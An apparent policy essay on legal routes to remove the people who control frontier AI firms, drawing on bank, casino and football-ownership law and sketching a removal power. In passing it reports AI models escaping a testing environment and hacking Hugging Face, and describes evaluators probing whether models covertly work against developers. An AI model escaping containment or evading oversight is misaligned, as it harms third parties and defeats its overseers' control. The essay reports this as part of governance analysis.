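British financial regulators have a similar power over banks. Under sections 191A to 191C of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the regulator can object to an existing controller on the same grounds that would justify refusing a buyer, such as a poor reputation or doubtful finances. It must consider whether the person's influence is likely to harm the sound and prudent management of the bank. It can then freeze the votes attached to the shares and ask a court to order their sale, whereas the football regulator can order a sale itself. The British bank powers apply after a purchase has gone through, where US bank law leaves a gap.

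### Judging the person or the act

| | Section 8(e): US banks | Nevada casinos | English football clubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds | Misconduct, effects and culpability | Any cause the commission deems reasonable | Lack of honesty, integrity or financial soundness, or wealth linked to serious crime |
| Proof | The agency must prove every test | The board brings a complaint and the commission decides | An owner fails unless the regulator finds him fit, but doubt about criminal wealth favours him |
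| Remedy against an owner | He loses his posts and his vote for directors | He loses his finding of suitability, and the commission can end his holding of voting shares | He must leave, and trustees can sell if he refuses |
| Appeal | To a federal court of appeals after the final order | To a state court after the final order | To a tribunal that can decide again whether he is suitable |

A suitability test lets a regulator act before the business suffers a loss. It also avoids a dispute over how much of the damage the owner caused, which took up much of Harry Calcutt's case. If an owner lies to his regulator, the lie is good evidence about his honesty whether or not anyone lost money.

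A suitability test can become a test of whether an owner is acceptable to the people in power. An official who dislikes an owner's politics, nationality or friends can usually find some reason to doubt his integrity, and a vague standard makes that decision hard to challenge. Political pressure can also protect a bad owner, especially one whose government invests heavily in the country. Nevada's broad wording does little to prevent either abuse. The Football Governance Act does more, because it lists the relevant matters and allows a full appeal, but owners still lose when the regulator is unsure, which weakens that protection.

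A test of proven misconduct makes it clearer to owners what they must not do, and it protects an unpopular owner who has broken no rule. But a regulator may have to wait to remove a dangerous owner until he does something it can prove. Regulators can abuse this kind of test too, because in a heavily regulated business they can search the records of someone they want to remove for a violation they would ignore in someone they liked. Section 8(e) makes this harder by also requiring culpability and a harm or gain, although a banker who cannot afford to fight may sign a consent order anyway.

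In practice the two tests overlap, because regulators rarely question a sitting owner's character without an accusation of misconduct. Wynn's case began with accusations by his employees, and any case against Sheikh Mansour would begin with a commission's findings. Under a suitability test, the regulator must still decide whether to believe the accusation, but it need not show that the conduct broke a banking-style rule or caused a loss.

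## What existing law can do to the people who control frontier AI firms

No American agency can test whether the head of a frontier AI firm is still suitable, the way the football regulator can test a club's owner. Anyone who wants to force out a person who already controls a firm through shares, votes or office has to use general laws on securities fraud, company directors and charities. Under those laws, a person can lose a job or a board seat but keeps their own shares and votes. The laws therefore threaten Sam Altman, whose power at OpenAI comes from his office, much more than they threaten Mark Zuckerberg, who holds most of the votes at Meta.

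### Who controls the five firms

| Firm | Who controls it | How |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a charity; Altman runs the company | The foundation appoints and removes the company's directors; Altman is chief executive |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust and seven co-founders | The trust elects most directors; the founders share a majority of most other votes |
| Google | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Shares with ten votes each in Alphabet, Google's parent |
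| Meta | Zuckerberg | Shares with ten votes each; he is also chairman and chief executive |
| xAI | Elon Musk | Shares with ten votes each in SpaceX, xAI's parent; he is also its chairman and chief executive |

In 2025 Page and Brin together held a little over half of Alphabet's votes, and Zuckerberg held about 61 percent of Meta's. Sundar Pichai is Alphabet's chief executive, so a law that reached only executives would not cover Page and Brin, who together can replace him.

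OpenAI's foundation gained its present rights over the for-profit company in a restructuring in October 2025. The company's directors can dismiss Altman, and an earlier board did so in November 2023, but he got his job back days later, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Most of the staff had threatened to leave, and the board could not keep him out despite its legal power to dismiss him.

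Anthropic, which went public in November 2026, has the most complicated arrangement. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trust as an independent body whose trustees have no financial interest in the firm. The trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The founders jointly hold one share carrying 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Each founder who stays gets one vote on how to use the share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

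The founders' share lapses once fewer than three of them have remained for 90 days (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). At least five founders would therefore have to leave before the group lost its majority. If the chief executive, Dario Amodei, were removed, the other six would still hold the majority.

The trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* pointed out, but it can replace the directors who can. It can do this without proving misconduct, so its power is broader than any of the legal routes below. That power may not be secure. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a blogger's close reading of the filing, that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

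Musk has the strongest position. Before SpaceX went public in June 2026, he controlled about 85 percent of its votes, according to Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company*. Wang and Binnie (2026) reported in *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows* that only the holders of the ten-vote shares can remove him as chairman or chief executive, and that he owns about 94 percent of those shares. Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor, told them this was uncommon, because a board can usually dismiss the chief executive, and a controlling shareholder who objects has to replace the board.

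In 2025 Musk said he wanted enough control over Tesla to steer it, but "not so much control that I can't be thrown out if I go crazy". At SpaceX, he cannot be removed without his own consent.

### SEC bars

The SEC can ask a federal court to bar someone from serving as an officer or director of any company that files reports with it. Under 15 USC 78u(d)(2), the court must find that the person committed securities fraud and that the conduct shows "unfitness" to serve. The bar can be permanent or last for a set period.

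The SEC must prove fraud before it can rely on "unfitness", so the word does not create a general test of character here, just as it did not when it appeared in the bank removal statute. Fraud requires intentional or reckless deception in connection with buying or selling securities. A chief executive who lied to investors about a model's safety tests might well have committed fraud, but one who described the dangers honestly and then released the model anyway probably would not have, however reckless the release. Anthropic's filing already warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Lichtenberg noted, so an investor would struggle to claim that the company had hidden those risks.

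The bar also covers only companies that report to the SEC, as Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX do. OpenAI was still private in May 2026, when The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described it as on track for one of the largest share offerings in history. A bar would not force out its chief executive, Altman, while the company stayed private, but he would have to step down before it could list its shares. The prospect of OpenAI losing access to the stock market might be enough to make him leave.

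A bar would restrict Zuckerberg less. He would lose both his posts at Meta, but he could still elect the board, because securities law has no equivalent of section 8(e)'s ban on voting for directors. The new chief executive would answer to directors whom Zuckerberg had chosen and could replace.

### How Musk lost Tesla's chair and kept the company

On 7 August 2018 Musk tweeted that he could take Tesla private at $420 a share and that he had secured funding. The SEC alleged that he had not discussed a price or other specific terms with any potential backer. Tesla's shares closed almost 11 percent higher that day (SEC, 2018).

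The agency sued him for fraud on 27 September and asked for a bar, which would have cost him the chief executive's job as well as his seat on the board. Tesla's shares fell more than 11 percent in after-hours trading, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Is Sued by SEC, Seeking a Ban, Over ‘Funding Secured’ Tweet* (2018). Two days later the SEC (2018) announced a settlement. Musk neither admitted nor denied the allegations. He and Tesla agreed to the following terms:

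- Musk would give up the chair to an independent chairman and could not return to it for three years.
- Tesla would appoint two new independent directors.
- A committee of independent directors would oversee new controls on Musk's public statements.
- Musk and Tesla would each pay $20 million, which would go to investors who had lost money.

Musk had 45 days to step down as Tesla's chairman but remained chief executive, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk Must Resign as Tesla Chairman in SEC Settlement* (2018). He also kept his board seat and his shares, roughly a fifth of the company. He lost the post that mattered least to how Tesla operated, since he would still run the factories and propose the strategy while someone else chaired the board's meetings.

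The fall in Tesla's share price suggests why the SEC accepted so little. Investors thought the company was worth much less without Musk, so barring him completely would have hurt the shareholders the agency was trying to protect. The same problem would be worse at a frontier AI firm worth more than a trillion dollars. Bank regulators face it less often, because few people believe a small bank depends on one irreplaceable executive.

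In February 2019, about four months after the final judgment, Musk told more than 24 million followers that Tesla would make around 500,000 cars that year. The SEC (2019) told the court that the figure was inaccurate and that he had not sought the approval the judgment required for such statements. The two sides settled that April by listing more precisely which topics needed approval. A regulator that leaves someone in office under restrictions has to keep checking that the person obeys them.

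Musk settled only two days after he was sued, while the FDIC took far longer to issue its orders against Harry Calcutt. But Musk did not have a majority of Tesla's votes at the time. A controller who does could accept the same terms and pick the next chairman himself.

### Section 225(c) of Delaware's corporation law

In 2025 Alphabet, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company were all Delaware corporations. Shareholders in Delaware normally remove a director by voting, but a director who holds most of the votes can block this. Section 225(c) of Delaware's corporation law, added in 2009 according to Fox Rothschild's *Challenges to Director Elections, Appointments, Removals or Resignations*, lets a court remove a director instead.

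Only the company, or a stockholder suing on its behalf, can ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to remove a director. Under the text in Justia's *2012 Delaware Code* (2012), the director must already have been convicted of a felony connected with their duties, or a court must have entered a judgment on the merits that they breached their duty of loyalty to the company. The Court of Chancery must then find that the director did not act in good faith and that removal is necessary to avoid irreparable harm. Thompson Hine's *Avoiding Tripwires*, a law firm's guide to removing directors, describes this as a limited exception to the rule that stockholders decide who is removed.

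Shocking Technologies asked the Court of Chancery to remove one of its directors without the earlier judgment, relying on the court's general powers. It accused him of interfering with its efforts to raise capital. Potter Anderson's *Shocking Technologies, Inc. v. Michael* reports that the judge dismissed the removal request in April 2012 but let the claim for breach of duty continue. The judge did not decide whether the court could ever remove a director outside section 225(c). Until a court decides that, the safe course is to win a lawsuit about the breach and then bring a second one about removal.

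Delaware courts treat a deliberate failure of oversight under *Caremark* as a breach of loyalty, so section 225(c) could in principle apply to a director who knew that a model was dangerous and consciously did nothing. It would rarely apply in practice, because most shareholder suits over poor oversight end in dismissal or settlement, and neither produces the judgment that the section requires. The irreparable harm must also be to the corporation, so a danger to the public would count only if it threatened the company too.

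No public official can start the case unless the government owns shares. At Anthropic, directors chosen by the trust could have the company apply. At Meta, an outside shareholder would probably have to apply, since Zuckerberg elects the directors.

Even a successful application removes someone only as a director. Zuckerberg would still be chief executive unless the board dismissed him, and he could use his votes to fill the empty seat with an ally, as the stockholders of Walter Cosgriff's bank could have done.

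The section does not apply to SpaceX, which is a Texas company. Texas lets a company block lawsuits by shareholders who together hold less than 3 percent of its stock, and SpaceX has adopted that limit. At the $1.77 trillion valuation of its June offering, 3 percent would be worth about $53 billion. SpaceX also requires arbitration and forbids investors from joining class actions. Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, told Mint that the company was "essentially closing off every possible avenue" for shareholders to have influence.

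### Charity law and the two attorneys general

Charity law gives public officials a larger role. Under section 5223 of California's Corporations Code, a court can remove a charity's director for fraudulent or dishonest acts, gross abuse of authority or discretion, or breach of the duties the code imposes on directors. The court can also bar the person from re-election for a period it chooses. According to Public.Law's *Corporations Code section 5223*, the state's Attorney General, a fellow director or a group of the charity's members can bring the case.

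California's law on ordinary companies is narrower than its law on charities. Under *Corporations Code section 304* (Public.Law), only shareholders with at least 10 percent of a class of shares can sue to remove a director, and a breach of duty is enough only if it involves dishonesty or gross abuse. The difference makes sense because shareholders can protect their own money, while a charity has no owners and needs somebody to act for the public.

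Section 5223 probably does not apply to OpenAI's foundation. The foundation operates from California but is incorporated in Delaware, and the law of the state of incorporation usually governs the removal of a corporation's directors.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California still have power over the foundation. Delaware's oversees charities chartered by the state, and California's oversees charitable assets held there. Either could sue if the foundation's directors misused its assets or abandoned its charitable purpose, but would have to prove a breach of the directors' duties or of that purpose. A court might remove a director responsible for the breach, though the *Shocking Technologies* decision leaves some doubt about the extent of Delaware judges' power to do so without a specific statute.

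The directors of OpenAI's foundation decide how to use its control over the company, so a court that replaced them would change who controls OpenAI. That makes removal from office much more powerful there than at Meta or SpaceX. But an attorney general who wanted Altman removed as chief executive would probably still have to persuade the company's directors to do it or a judge to order it.

The attorneys general used their influence in 2025, when OpenAI wanted to restructure without their opposition. The foundation kept its right to appoint and remove the company's directors, and its safety committee kept the authority to halt model releases. These terms protect the foundation's control, but they do not let either attorney general dismiss Altman.

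Delaware's Attorney General also has a much blunter power over both charities and ordinary companies. Under section 284 of the state's corporation law, she can ask the Court of Chancery to revoke a corporation's charter if the corporation abuses its powers. The Comptroller of the Currency had a similarly drastic option against Maverick National Bank. An attorney general seems very unlikely to put an AI firm and its thousands of employees at risk to remove one person.

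### The attempt to remove Sam Altman

A private plaintiff has already asked a court to remove the head of a frontier AI firm. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it money, sued Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the company and Microsoft, arguing that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed an understanding that it would remain a nonprofit. He asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman from leadership, undo the restructuring and return an estimated $134 billion to the nonprofit, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Jury Hands Victory to Sam Altman and OpenAI*. OpenAI denied promising to stay a nonprofit forever and said Musk had sued because he could not control the company.

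On 18 May 2026, a jury in Oakland, California, rejected Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). All nine jurors agreed that he had sued too late. They did not decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission (Daily Journal, 2026, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*). The verdict was advisory, so Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had the final decision. She had indicated beforehand that she would very likely follow the verdict (The Next Web, *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*).

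The outcome does not settle whether a court could have removed Altman. Witnesses called him dishonest during the three-week trial, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, but the jury did not decide whether they were right. If Musk had won on the merits, he would still have needed to convince the judge that removing two executives was a suitable remedy for breaking an understanding with a donor. Ordering the company to repay the nonprofit would have been a more familiar remedy.

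The case also shows the weakness of relying on private plaintiffs. Musk had the money to sue a company valued at $852 billion, but he also owned a competitor that would have gained from its troubles. A plaintiff without such a motive would be more credible but could seldom afford to sue. Public regulators do not usually compete with the people they want to remove, though they miss deadlines too, as the FDIC did with one of Roque De La Fuente's loans.

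### Fines and recalls under AI laws

Several laws deal specifically with the most capable AI models, but the main ones penalise companies and do not provide for removing anyone.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Only the Attorney General can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes.

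New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. That department can remove bank officers under New York's banking law, but the RAISE Act does not give it the same power over AI executives.

The European Union's AI Act is more forceful. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Such an order may protect the public faster than removing an executive would, because it deals with the dangerous product directly. But the same people would still decide what the company built next.

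The accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 covers internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. It is voluntary, so the government cannot punish a company for breaking it, let alone remove the person in charge. But if a chief executive told investors the company was following the accord when he knew it was not, the SEC might be able to treat the false statement as fraud and seek a bar.

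## What a removal power for frontier AI firms would need

Several bills before Congress in 2026 would let the government stop a dangerous AI model, take away a company's right to operate or send its executives to prison. As their sponsors and the press describe them, none would let an agency remove a person from a frontier AI firm or bar that person from the industry. There is no known published proposal for such a power, though one may exist. The bank statute is therefore the only detailed model, and the design below adapts its section 8(e) part by part.

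### Bills that target companies and models

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, comes closest to bank supervision. It would let a new under secretary of commerce license independent organisations to assess AI companies, and let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026)). Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026)).

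A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban AI that exceeds human performance across most tasks and require companies building advanced AI to hold a federal charter, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. A company that broke the ban could lose its charter, which the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* calls the "corporate death penalty". Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that decision-makers who recklessly violated the law could face up to 20 years in prison. A prison sentence would remove a chief executive only after a criminal trial, and a majority shareholder could still vote their shares from prison.

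Other proposals also focus on the company. ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on powerful AI, wants developers to get a licence before training a model with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Lawfare describes a system in which a company would need a single licence before starting development and would have to keep meeting its conditions through training and release. A 2025 Senate bill, reproduced by Congress.wiki, would impose a fine of at least $1 million a day on anyone who deployed an advanced system without complying with its requirements.

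A licensing agency could perhaps refuse a licence because of who runs the company. That would pressure a board to replace its chief executive, but an owner with most of the votes might fight the refusal instead, and the agency would then have to close the whole company to remove one person.

Licensing has critics too. When the White House was reportedly considering requiring government approval of new models, Lyons (2026) argued in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* that mandatory vetting would do little for security while harming innovation and competition. A removal power would avoid part of this objection because it would not delay a release by a company whose leaders had done nothing wrong.

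### A licence, or at least a list of firms

An insured bank needs a charter and deposit insurance. *The Banker Removal Power* points out that removal law treats banks as public franchises, which makes it easier to justify barring a banker from running one. Licensing also makes a ban practical, because everyone can find out which institutions a barred person must stay away from.

AI firms hold no comparable licence. A founder barred from the five firms that now lead the field could raise money, rent computing power and start a sixth. Congress could prevent this without licensing anyone, by applying the ban to any company that trains a model above a certain size. But a fixed threshold like ControlAI's would soon be out of date. As computing gets cheaper, the threshold would cover ordinary businesses, and better training methods might let someone build a dangerous model below it, so an agency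 would need the power to revise it.

The bank statute's list of covered people would also need rewriting. "Controlling stockholder" fits Mark Zuckerberg well enough, but it fits less well for Anthropic's founders, who share one block of votes, or the trustees who elect most of its directors. A better definition would cover anyone who can, alone or with others, choose or dismiss most of the directors or the chief executive. The law should also cover those who control a parent company, as section 1818(b)(3) does for banks, since Google and xAI both belong to larger groups.

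### What would count as unsafe

When the FDIC said that Harry Calcutt had made an unsafe loan, it could cite his bank's own policy on guarantees and generations of experience with borrowers who cannot pay. The AI industry has no similar body of practice for deciding how many failed safety tests are too many. OpenAI says there are no standards yet even for how outside evaluators should work, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report carried by HeadTopics.

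An agency that could remove people for "unsafe" AI development would have to invent the standard during the case. The accused could fairly say that nobody had told them the rule, and the agency might punish a founder for a disagreement about a hard technical question. The Senate Banking Committee had the same worry about bankers in 1966, even though banking was already an old industry.

Written conditions are a better basis. Section 8(e) already treats violating a written condition as misconduct, and that provision would work at an AI firm with little change. An agency could require a company to run certain tests, show every result to its directors before a release, and answer evaluators truthfully. It could also hold companies to the safety frameworks they publish under California law, but it would need to set a minimum, because a company could otherwise protect its founder by making its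 framework vaguer.

The law must require the tests themselves. If it only punished founders for hiding bad results, a cautious founder might run fewer tests to reduce the risk of liability.

### Harm to people outside the firm

Section 8(e) requires loss to the bank, harm to its depositors or gain to the insider. These cover most of what the public has to fear from a bad manager at a bank, but an AI firm may harm people who have no connection with it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. If Congress only replaced "bank" with "AI firm", an agency would have to consider OpenAI's losses or its executives' gains, rather than the harm to Hugging Face.

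The FRONTIER Act offers a more suitable measure. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage, according to PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*. The attack on Hugging Face might not reach that threshold, but a high threshold is reasonable for a sanction this severe. The law would also have to cover risks that have not yet caused harm, as the bank statute does when depositors' interests "could" suffer.

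Proving such a risk would be difficult. A bank examiner can compare a doubtful loan with thousands of earlier ones, but an AI agency would have to rely on a few tests and on experts who disagree about them. The agency would also face a version of Judge Murphy's question in Calcutt's case, which is how much danger a model added if a rival had already released an equally capable one.

The agency could avoid most of that argument if it had to prove only that the person had knowingly defeated a safeguard against catastrophic harm, and did not have to estimate how much more likely the harm had become. The test should probably drop personal gain, because almost any successful release enriches a founder who owns billions of dollars of stock.

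### Evaluators do not yet do an examiner's job

Bank regulators can prove dishonesty partly because their examiners question bankers and keep the answers. False answers made up much of the case against Calcutt, Roque De La Fuente and Claudia Russ Anderson. AI firms have no government examiners, but in September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would embed independent evaluators with access similar to its employees', and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

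More than 100 researchers and others soon signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to have full editorial control, and said that companies should not own evaluators or tie their pay to what they find.

Anthropic moved first, saying in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. OpenAI named four evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

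| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it will examine | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards a model for success | METR sets its priorities within agreed limits |
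| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation | Six weeks from early December, unpaid |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The terms are more restrictive than Altman's promise suggested. Transluce, a nonprofit, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But it can tell the public which requests OpenAI refused, and it will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

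Apollo has similar rights to explain its limits, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). But if an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, complained to NPR that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI said that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

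In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. He wrote that Goodfire's role is much like contract work, and cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion.

The companies have been wary of what evaluators might publish. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the talks said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control in early October. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions and that its previous evaluators had controlled their own conclusions, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information.

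An evaluator under these terms might well discover that a model is dangerous. It would find it much harder to prove that the chief executive knew and ordered everyone to keep quiet, because that evidence is in private messages and employees' memories. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model itself. Evidence against the people in charge also depends on the company's procedures as much as on the model.

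Employees may also be afraid to help. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

A removal power would need investigators who can demand documents and question staff under penalty of law. The Sanders bill would come closest, since it would give regulators full access to a company's systems, staff and facilities. An agency could also use reports from embedded evaluators, but if those reports could lead to a founder's removal, the company would have a strong reason to restrict evaluators further. The law would have to compel companies to give evaluators access before the agency could safely use them as witnesses.

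### An invented case: Keller and the hidden test

In a hypothetical case, Keller is the founder, chairman and chief executive of Tarn, an AI firm worth $500 billion. She owns 12 percent of the shares, but hers carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, so she has about 58 percent of the votes. Tarn's safety committee, made up of three other directors, refuses to approve a new model until staff run more tests.

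In those tests, the model takes control of a simulated power grid in nine of twenty attempts, and Tarn's safeguards fail to stop it. Keller tells the staff to say nothing. She tells the committee and an outside evaluator that the tests are unfinished, overrides the committee, and releases the model. Two weeks later an engineer reports her to the government. The model sells well, and nobody has yet used it in an attack.

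| Test | Section 8(e), applied to an AI firm | Redrafted for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Misconduct | Probably met: she deceived her fellow directors | Met: she broke a written duty to disclose the result |
| Effects | Doubtful: the firm has lost nothing, so the agency must prove that she gained | Met if she defeated a safeguard against catastrophic harm |
| Culpability | Met: she lied | Met: she lied, and she disregarded the danger to the public |

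**Misconduct.** Under the bank tests, Keller's lie to the committee looks like a breach of fiduciary duty, similar to De La Fuente's silence about the land. She could reply that the duty protects the company and that the release has been very good for it. The agency would find it harder to prove an unsafe practice, since Tarn faces no obvious risk of financial loss and the industry has few settled standards. Under the redrafted test, the agency could rely on a written condition requiring directors to see the results before a release.

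**Effects.** The bank version probably does not work here, because Tarn has no depositors and has made money. The agency could argue that Keller gained because her shares rose after the launch, but the OCC failed with a similar argument against Russ Anderson. The agency would have to show that the release raised the share price, and that Tarn would not have released the model then if Keller had told the truth. Even if it succeeded, the case would depend on that week's share price and have little to do with the power grid. If criminals later used the model to cause a blackout and the victims sued Tarn, the company's losses could satisfy the test, but the agency would be acting too late.

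The redrafted version would let the agency act before a blackout. Keller could still argue that the simulated grid was unrealistically easy to attack, or that a rival's model could do the same. The first argument is legitimate, and expert witnesses should address it, because a test that shows no real danger should not end anyone's career. The second should affect the penalty more than the finding, since she did not know the safeguard was useless when she defeated it.

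**Culpability.** Dishonesty is the easiest part to prove if the engineer's account holds up. If Keller had not lied, the agency would have to show willful or continuing disregard. The bank statute requires that disregard to be for the institution's safety or soundness, which fits poorly because Tarn is thriving. The redraft would refer to public safety instead.

Suppose instead that Keller had shown everyone the result, argued that the danger was small, and released the model over the committee's objection. The agency could remove her only if a written rule required the committee's approval and she broke that rule with willful disregard for public safety. Without such a rule she would keep her job, as Walter Cosgriff did at his Salt Lake City bank. Congress would have to decide in advance whether a safety committee can overrule a founder, because an agency should not settle that question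 by removing a founder from office.

### Freezing votes, selling shares and converting them

If Keller were banned from voting for directors, as under section 8(e), the holders of the other 42 percent of Tarn's votes would choose its board. Freezing all her votes would also keep her from deciding a merger or a change to Tarn's governing rules. An agency can easily lift a freeze if she wins her case, so a freeze also suits a temporary suspension.

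Under some companies' rules, freezing a controller's votes may not be enough. At SpaceX, only holders of the ten-vote shares can dismiss Elon Musk, who owns nearly all of them. If an agency froze his votes, the decision would pass to the other holders of those shares, who might be his allies. The order itself would therefore have to remove him from office.

A forced sale, which English football's regulator can impose, would end Keller's financial interest and her hope of returning. But her shares are worth $60 billion, so few buyers could afford them, and a hurried sale might push down the price for every other investor. If the shares kept their ten votes each, the buyer would become Tarn's new controller, and the agency would have to vet that person too.

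A better remedy would be to convert Keller's shares into ordinary ones with one vote each. She would keep her 12 percent of the company but have only 12 percent of the votes. Tarn would not have to find a buyer, and no new controller would take her place. Because conversion is hard to undo, it should wait until her appeals are over. Conversion would not help against an owner who held most of the ordinary shares. That owner would have to sell or hand the votes to an independent trustee, as James Leuthe did.

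### How a President could abuse the power

A government could use the same power to take control of an AI firm or frighten its owners. A President might want a company to change its chatbot's answers before an election, or to build a surveillance tool that its founder has refused to supply. To get the company to comply, an official might only need to call and mention that the agency was reviewing the founder's record. Federal officials reportedly made a similar threat to Bank of America's leaders in 2008.

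Congress can no longer rely on an independent agency to prevent this. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the President may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld their protection (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026). Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the President must be able to remove officials who exercise his power, so that they stay accountable to him and he to the public (Texas Standard).

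That is a serious argument for letting elected leaders control important policies, but it is less persuasive when an agency is judging one person, especially one the President dislikes.

Roberts left some exceptions, citing the Federal Reserve and the federal courts as examples of offices that do not necessarily hold executive power (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). On the same day, the Court ruled 5–4 that Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to dismiss, could stay in office while her lawsuit continued. The narrow ruling rested on the administration's failure to let her argue her case (Bomboy, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, 2026). A new AI agency would look much more like the Federal Trade Commission than the Federal Reserve.

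Fixed terms for the agency's leaders would therefore offer little protection, because the President could dismiss them early. In any case, the main bills would give their powers to Cabinet departments, which the President already controlled before *Slaughter*.

Court approval is a much better safeguard. The agency would investigate and bring the case, but a federal judge, whom the President cannot dismiss, would decide whether to remove anyone. Congress could require clear and convincing evidence, the higher standard that Saul Ortega wanted. A court could also use a jury, which would avoid much of the dispute in Frank Bonan's case. An AI agency would probably find that dispute harder to win, because hiding a test result resembles fraud and the government has no long history of supervising AI firms.

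An agency could use the threat of removal to pressure a controller into leaving by agreement, without a judge ever reviewing the case. The law could therefore require the agency to publish any such agreement, with the reasons, and make it void until a judge approves it. The law should also forbid the government from buying the controller's shares or choosing the successor. The legal scholar Saule Omarova's proposed "golden share" would give the federal government a seat on the boards of large banks. A similar seat at an AI firm would give an administration seeking control of the firm permanent influence over it.

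Presidents can also protect their friends by telling an agency to drop a case. Congress could reduce that risk by letting a company's independent directors go to court as well, although at a firm like Tarn the controller could replace them before they filed. The law would have to protect their seats during the case.

### Suspension while a case continues

The FDIC took nearly thirteen years to reach its second order against Calcutt and more than three and a half years to reach its order against Bonan. An AI firm could release many new models in that time. Keller could also destroy the evidence or punish the engineer who reported her.

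Under section 8(e), a suspended banker has to ask a court for a stay. For an AI firm, the agency should have to go to court. It might, for instance, be able to suspend Keller and freeze her votes for ten days on its own authority, but need a judge's approval to continue. The judge could extend the suspension for up to six months, and renew it after that only if the agency was ready for trial or Keller had caused the delay.

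Even a short suspension could ruin an innocent founder's reputation, and a hostile government would find suspension the easiest part of the power to abuse. An agency should not suspend someone merely because a model is dangerous, since an order to stop the model, like those in the FRONTIER and Kill Switch bills, would protect the public faster. Suspension makes sense when the person is likely to obstruct the investigation, defy such an order or release something equally dangerous.

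### Founders the company cannot easily replace

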